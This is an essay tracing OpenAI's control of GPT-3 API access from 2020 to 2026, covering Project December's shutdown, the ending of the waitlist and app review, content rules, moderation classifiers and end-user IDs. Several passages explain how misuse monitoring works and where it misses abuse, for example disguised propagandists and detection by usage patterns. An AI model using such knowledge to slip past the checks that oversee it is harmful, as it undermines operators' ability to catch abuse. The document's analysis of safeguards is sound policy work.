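Rohrer's chatbot service, Project December, had been open to the public for about a year when OpenAI intervened. He had started it in summer 2020 with a login borrowed from a beta tester, which let him bypass the waitlist. Shortly before the shutdown, Rohrer told CodeNewbie that his work had been possible only by "flying under OpenAI's radar".

After a newspaper told the story of the man who had simulated his dead fiancée, Rohrer gave up that advantage by asking OpenAI for more capacity to handle the new visitors. Within days of the article, OpenAI told him it was concerned that people might train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021).

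Project December would have been difficult to review even if Rohrer had applied, because users could create their own personalities. Each one required only a short introduction and one sample line of speech, and one user had made about 125. Rohrer's own creations included Samantha and a machine that regarded humans as cockroaches. He said that only a few words of introduction separated the friendly Samantha from a character who begged him to end its suffering. A reviewer who spent a day talking to Samantha would have learned little about the others, which is a good argument for the monitoring that OpenAI wanted.

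Rohrer objected on privacy grounds and also thought OpenAI's reasons were weak. The company had told him that a depressed user might ask a chatbot whether to kill himself and be told yes, or that someone might ask how to vote and follow the advice. Rohrer found the voting example silly. He told The Register that the idea that these chatbots were dangerous was "laughable", and that consenting adults could choose to talk to an AI.

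Rohrer had a point about voting, since people take political advice from many sources. The suicide example is much harder to dismiss. Adler remembered GPT-3 as "quite unhinged", and Rohrer himself said it might begin a sensible recipe for banana cream pie and end by adding a ground-up mouse. He also believed Samantha could seem conscious, and he had seen a grieving man talk to a simulation of the woman he had lost. A chatbot that can affect people that deeply can probably also harm some of them.

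### What OpenAI reported in March 2022

On 3 March 2022 OpenAI published its review of almost two years of selling access. Adler was one of its eight authors, and they thanked Campbell for feedback. They reported that OpenAI had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than the company had prepared for.

OpenAI had mainly expected influence operations, which its researchers had studied since before GPT-3. It had built its guidelines and detection systems around dangers such as misleading political content and malware written by Codex, its code-generating model. But it also found people using its models to advertise dubious medical products and role-play racist fantasies, uses it had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common.

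Influence operations were not necessarily rare. A competent propagandist would try to look like an ordinary customer, whereas a spammer sends many messages and someone acting out a racist fantasy doesn't try to disguise the text. OpenAI's restrictions may also have deterred some propagandists. Still, OpenAI had designed its rules before it had much evidence of how people would abuse the model, and some of its guesses were wrong.

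OpenAI's limits on the length of generated text were one example. When it piloted longer outputs, it found that the limits had "little effect on policy violations". It came to think that short text might be the greater risk, because people could use it to promote or draw attention to misleading content. Someone could, for example, post a few dozen fake comments under a false article with only a few words in each. But the limits had clearly hindered developers with harmless products, such as the team that gave up on its Polish product descriptions.

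OpenAI also admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse where it had no clear policy. It did not name the cases, but AI Dungeon would fit. Without a written rule, staff have to decide what is forbidden before they can tell a customer to stop, and OpenAI had spent months on that question for erotica.

By March 2022 OpenAI had built new classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It had also found that academic tests of language models often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some tests were too narrow, for instance measuring only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm together as "toxicity". Few covered erotic content, which OpenAI had found was correlated with misuse.

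It is harder to judge how well the controls worked. OpenAI wrote that its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but gave no figures for the comparison. It also did not say whether by "actors" it meant developers or their users, which affects how common the misuse appears. Hundreds of developers would have been at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands on the API, while hundreds of end users would have been a far smaller share of all end users.

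OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It published no approval rate for applications and no error rate for its reviewers. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors, but without such figures outsiders could not tell whether it was catching most of the misuse or only a little.

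## The end of the waitlist in 2021 and of application review in 2022

By the time it published those findings, OpenAI had already opened GPT-3 to almost anyone who wanted to try it. On 18 November 2021, it announced that developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting straight away. It credited the change to its "progress with safeguards".

The announcement only changed who could get an account. Developers still needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product, as Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported the same day. Other outlets were less clear. The news site Voicebot wrote in *OpenAI Ends GPT-3 API Waitlist* (2021) that individual access approval was "no longer necessary", which was true of accounts but could easily be read as covering products too. IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available*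 called it "unclear" whether OpenAI would still review projects individually. OpenAI had not replied to IT Pro's inquiry before publication.

The waitlist and application review guarded against different people. Review applied to products that served more than five people, so someone who wanted GPT-3 to write spam or fake comments for their own use had nothing to submit. The waitlist was the only check OpenAI made on that person before giving them access, and although it was weak, it slowed them down. After the waitlist ended in November 2021, OpenAI had to catch such people by watching what they did with the model.

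### The safeguards OpenAI credited

The first improvement OpenAI listed was the Instruct series, versions of GPT-3 that it had trained to follow instructions. The original model only continues text, so if a user asks it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might do so, or it might list other things to explain to six-year-olds.

OpenAI described its training method in March 2022, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Labellers compared its models' outputs for the same prompts, and OpenAI used their preferences as a reward signal to train GPT-3 further. The labellers judged the new models' outputs more appropriate and found that the models followed explicit constraints more reliably. The models on sale in November may have differed somewhat from those in the paper.

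Following instructions better makes the model more useful to a developer who tells it to talk only about cooking. It helps less against a user with bad intentions, because the model will presumably also follow a spammer's instructions better. OpenAI acknowledged part of this difficulty in its March 2022 review, noting that the "user" whose intentions the model followed might be either the developer or the person using the developer's app. It also wrote that developers "overwhelmingly" preferred the Instruct models to the originals. OpenAI therefore had a good commercial reason to offer them, although it said it had built them for research on long-term alignment problems.

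The announcement also credited "specialized endpoints for more truthful question-answering". An endpoint is an address to which a program sends one particular kind of request. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) describes one called Answers, through which GPT-3 answered customers' questions using material a company supplied, such as product guides. This probably reduced invented answers in customer support, but only if the developer had accurate documents and chose to use the feature. It did not make advertising text more truthful, and Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of products and partnerships, told Axios that customers were building "a lot of copywriting".

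The free content filter worked only if the developer ran it, and someone working alone to generate spam had no reason to run it. OpenAI said it was testing filters for specific categories of content with some customers, which suggests it had found a single rating for all content too crude.

OpenAI operated two safeguards itself. It reviewed applications before launch, seeing only what developers showed it, and afterward monitored how people actually used them. Monitoring had detected the sexual stories about children in AI Dungeon that spring, though belatedly. OpenAI published very little about how its monitoring worked, and Axios reported only that the company had created automated tools to identify problematic text.

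### The new content rules

OpenAI added "content guidelines" to its policies on 15 November, three days before the announcement. Its use-case guidelines had sorted applications by type, but staff who monitor text need rules about what the text may contain. The new guidelines named nine categories of text that customers could not knowingly generate or let others knowingly generate: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political content, spam, deception and malware.

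Some of the definitions were very broad. The political category covered any content "attempting to influence the political process". Read literally, that would include a letter asking a member of parliament to get a road repaired. The rule on violence applied to text that glorified or promoted violence, or celebrated suffering, so an ordinary war story was acceptable. But the rule on self-harm also banned text that depicted it, which would rule out many serious novels.

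The adult category covered content meant to cause sexual excitement and exempted sex education and wellness. OpenAI said it was banning such content because its system was "not currently able to reliably discern harmful from acceptable use". It intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its filters improved. This fits fairly well with Steven Adler's later account of the ban, though the announcement did not mention users' attachment to chatbots.

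This was an awkward admission in a post about progress with safeguards, but a total ban is a reasonable response to the problem. A classifier can detect sexual content much more easily than it can predict whether that content will hurt anyone, so a ban is easier to enforce than a rule with exceptions. However, a ban also affects people with harmless uses, such as romance novelists.

### What OpenAI showed

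OpenAI published no measurements with the announcement. It didn't say how much less harmful text the Instruct models produced, how much the filter missed, or how many customers its monitoring had caught. Welinder told Axios that the rate of misuse OpenAI had identified so far had "been really, really low", but the article includes no figure. OpenAI would also have identified little misuse if its detection had been poor.

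In a March 2022 post, OpenAI wrote that it had ended the waitlist after "building more confidence" in its ability to detect and respond to misuse. But it also wrote that reliably classifying individual outputs was difficult, that measuring their social impact was even harder, and that its internal studies had often "raised more questions than answers".

VentureBeat's coverage of the announcement also cited outside research. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that GPT-3 could write text capable of radicalising people into far-right extremism, and a group at Georgetown University had used it to write misinformation, including tweets and slanted versions of news articles. These studies examined what GPT-3 could produce for someone trying to get such text from it. They didn't measure how often OpenAI's customers tried, or whether OpenAI would have noticed, so they are compatible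 with Welinder's claim.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop turning customers away. Microsoft had just introduced its own service for selling GPT-3 to businesses, and Axios observed that ending the waitlist should help OpenAI grow. Welinder argued that it was better to start "when the stakes are low in some sense" and build up tools and staff from there. This is a decent argument for opening up early, but it applies however good or bad the safeguards are. The added risk was probably modest, because tens of thousands of developers already had access.

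### How application review ended

OpenAI took application review apart over the following year. OpenAI lists the steps in the changelog of its usage policies:

| Date | Change | What a developer had to do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2022 | Simpler guidelines for copywriting and article writing | Apply and wait for approval |
| 9 March 2022 | Guidelines reorganised as "App Review" | Apply and wait for approval |
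| 7 June 2022 | Guidelines rearranged into categories of application, each with its own requirements | Meet the requirements, apply and wait for approval |
| 25 October 2022 | No more waiting for approval | Submit a form, follow the policies and send end-user IDs |
| 9 November 2022 | No more registration | Follow the policies |

The changes in the first half of the year made the rules easier to read, but developers still had to build a product without knowing whether OpenAI would approve it. A developer in the forum thread *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, probably from 2022, worried that fantasy violence would get a storytelling app rejected and asked for a "pre-review". They found they could email OpenAI's support staff, who were helping.

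Nothing OpenAI published that summer suggested that it was about to stop requiring approval for applications. On 2 June it released *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) jointly with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two other companies that sold access to language models. The recommendations advise companies to build systems that enforce their usage guidelines, and list "application approval prior to production access" among the possible measures, along with rate limits, content filtering and monitoring for anomalous activity. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support.

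Less than five months later, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. This did not breach the recommendations, which committed nobody to much. They say only that enforcement "may include" such measures, and the three companies expected the recommendations to change significantly.

Under the October rules, a developer could launch an application immediately after filling in a form headed "App Registration". OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a screen recording of under two minutes showing what the application did and who it was for. The older form had required a video of the product handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, whereas on the new one developers could choose which safety features, if any, to mention.

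In return, developers had to confirm that they were sending end-user IDs. An end-user ID is a code that an application attaches to each request so that OpenAI can tell the application's users apart. If one of a writing app's 10,000 users is producing spam, OpenAI can use the IDs to tell the developer which one. Without them, all the requests would reach OpenAI under the developer's name, and OpenAI could cut off the whole app or ask the developer to investigate. The ID need not reveal who the person is, because a developer can scramble an email address into a meaningless string that stays the same each time.

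OpenAI required the registration form for only two weeks. On 9 November it dropped the requirement and said it would use "a combination of automated and manual methods" to look for violations. In the notice, which a developer copied into the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI also said it believed this would be "more effective at preventing misuse" while causing developers less trouble. By then, OpenAI had required approval before launch for a little over two years.

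### Why OpenAI thought monitoring was enough

On 10 August 2022, OpenAI released the Moderation endpoint, a free and more accurate successor to the content filter. According to *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), it checked whether text was sexual, hateful or violent, or promoted self-harm. Inworld, an early customer, used it to keep virtual characters' dialogue suitable for their audiences.

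This time OpenAI explained its methods. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes writing detailed definitions of each category, checking the quality of the human labels and using active learning to capture rare events. In active learning, software picks the examples that would be most useful for people to label next. Most traffic is harmless, so people labelling a random sample would see few examples of the worst text. The researchers reported that their classifiers outperformed off-the-shelf models, and OpenAI released its evaluation data so that outsiders could run their own tests.

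The endpoint's four categories left out much of what OpenAI's content rules banned, including spam, deception and political campaigning. Those are difficult to recognise from the words alone. A fake review can read exactly like a real one, and what gives it away is that the same customer has generated 400 others. To catch that, OpenAI had to look at patterns of use, and it published no comparable account of how well it did so. (It later rebuilt the moderation tool on its GPT-4o model, adding images and more categories of harm, as OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* describes.)

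The changelog dates the end of review to autumn 2022, but OpenAI publicised it only on 1 March 2023, when it opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists "removing our pre-launch review" among changes OpenAI had made over the past six months, which fits the changelog's date, and attributes the removal to better automated monitoring. Sam Altman mentioned it in a tweet that day, which Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported the removal as a new policy, which makes it easy to misdate the end of review to March 2023.

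A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI ended application review because its monitoring had "significantly improved" over the past year and because "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". The second reason is the closest OpenAI came to publishing an approval rate. If reviewers were approving nearly everything, they were delaying many harmless products to stop a few bad ones.

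But some developers read the guidelines and never applied, like the team that gave up on its Polish product descriptions, and others changed their products after feedback from OpenAI. Reviewers may have approved almost everything because the rules had already discouraged or improved the products they would have rejected, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that review had little effect. TechCrunch also pointed out that an automated system would reduce the workload of OpenAI's staff and let the company take on more customers, at a time when it was under growing pressure to make money.

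### What developers and the public gained and lost

Developers could now launch as soon as they were ready. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, a forum discussion of the October change, one developer recalled "long delays" under the old system and described the new one as a kind of self-assessment. Another was wary of spending months on an app, "only to discover I misunderstood the rules". Developers had also built their apps before review under the old system, but a refusal came before the product had customers, whereas now OpenAI might shut down a business that was already running.

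The rules did not always make clear what was allowed. When registration ended, a developer asked whether an app could have its users supply their own API keys, since the policies didn't appear to forbid it. Nobody in the thread knew the answer, which a reviewer could have given in one email. The participants tried to work out what OpenAI could detect, and one suggested that it might notice a single server using many keys.

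Without application review, OpenAI would generally discover a harmful product after people had started using it. Review works well for products like Thoughts, the website that turned single words into tweets in 2020, because anyone who typed in a few sensitive words could see the problem.

Review worked much less well for open-ended products, where the danger depended on what users chose to type. OpenAI knew AI Dungeon well and still needed monitoring to learn how some people were playing it. Monitoring also keeps working when a developer changes a product after launch. OpenAI was probably right that, if it could do only one of the two, monitoring would catch more misuse. It could have kept a short review for the riskiest categories, which its June guidelines had already separated out, and it never publicly explained why it didn't.

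OpenAI was also becoming more comfortable with products it had once resisted. In 2021 it had set a very high bar for general friendship chatbots, but in its March 2023 announcement it promoted My AI, a "friendly, customizable chatbot" that Snapchat had just introduced for paying subscribers.

### Where OpenAI still requires approval in 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI still generally relies on monitoring, but not all of it happens after the fact. OpenAI tells developers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and that an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high level will receive an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It can also delay the reply to a suspicious user while it runs further checks, and withhold the reply if the checks fail. These measures currently target risky activity in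 biology and chemistry.

OpenAI still uses end-user IDs, which it now calls "safety identifiers". It can use them to block one person instead of a whole organisation, and it says it cannot currently reverse such a block. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifiers but does not require them, so OpenAI now asks for less on this point than it did in October 2022. A block works only if the developer also stops that person from opening another account.

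With later detection, a campaign can still be under way before OpenAI acts. In August 2026 the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts from Russia that were promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). By then the operators had built a website of copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia, though they seem to have reached few people.

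Monitoring also conflicts with some customers' wish that OpenAI keep none of their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a system that would look for patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the underlying text. Anthropic had instead required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days if they wanted to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

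OpenAI has kept or restored prior approval in a few areas. Its usage policies effective 20 November 2026 require its review and approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for services that give other people direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives model routers and AI gateways, which pass customers' requests to AI models, as examples of such services. Approved services must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse. An app that only uses a model to run its own features does not need this approval.

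The rule on resellers is similar to OpenAI's refusal in 2021 to approve apps that simply reproduced the API for people without a key. In both cases, people would send their requests through another company, which makes misuse harder for OpenAI to trace. OpenAI also runs a special access programme for the life sciences, through which organisations can apply for a less restricted version of its services if their beneficial work requires it.
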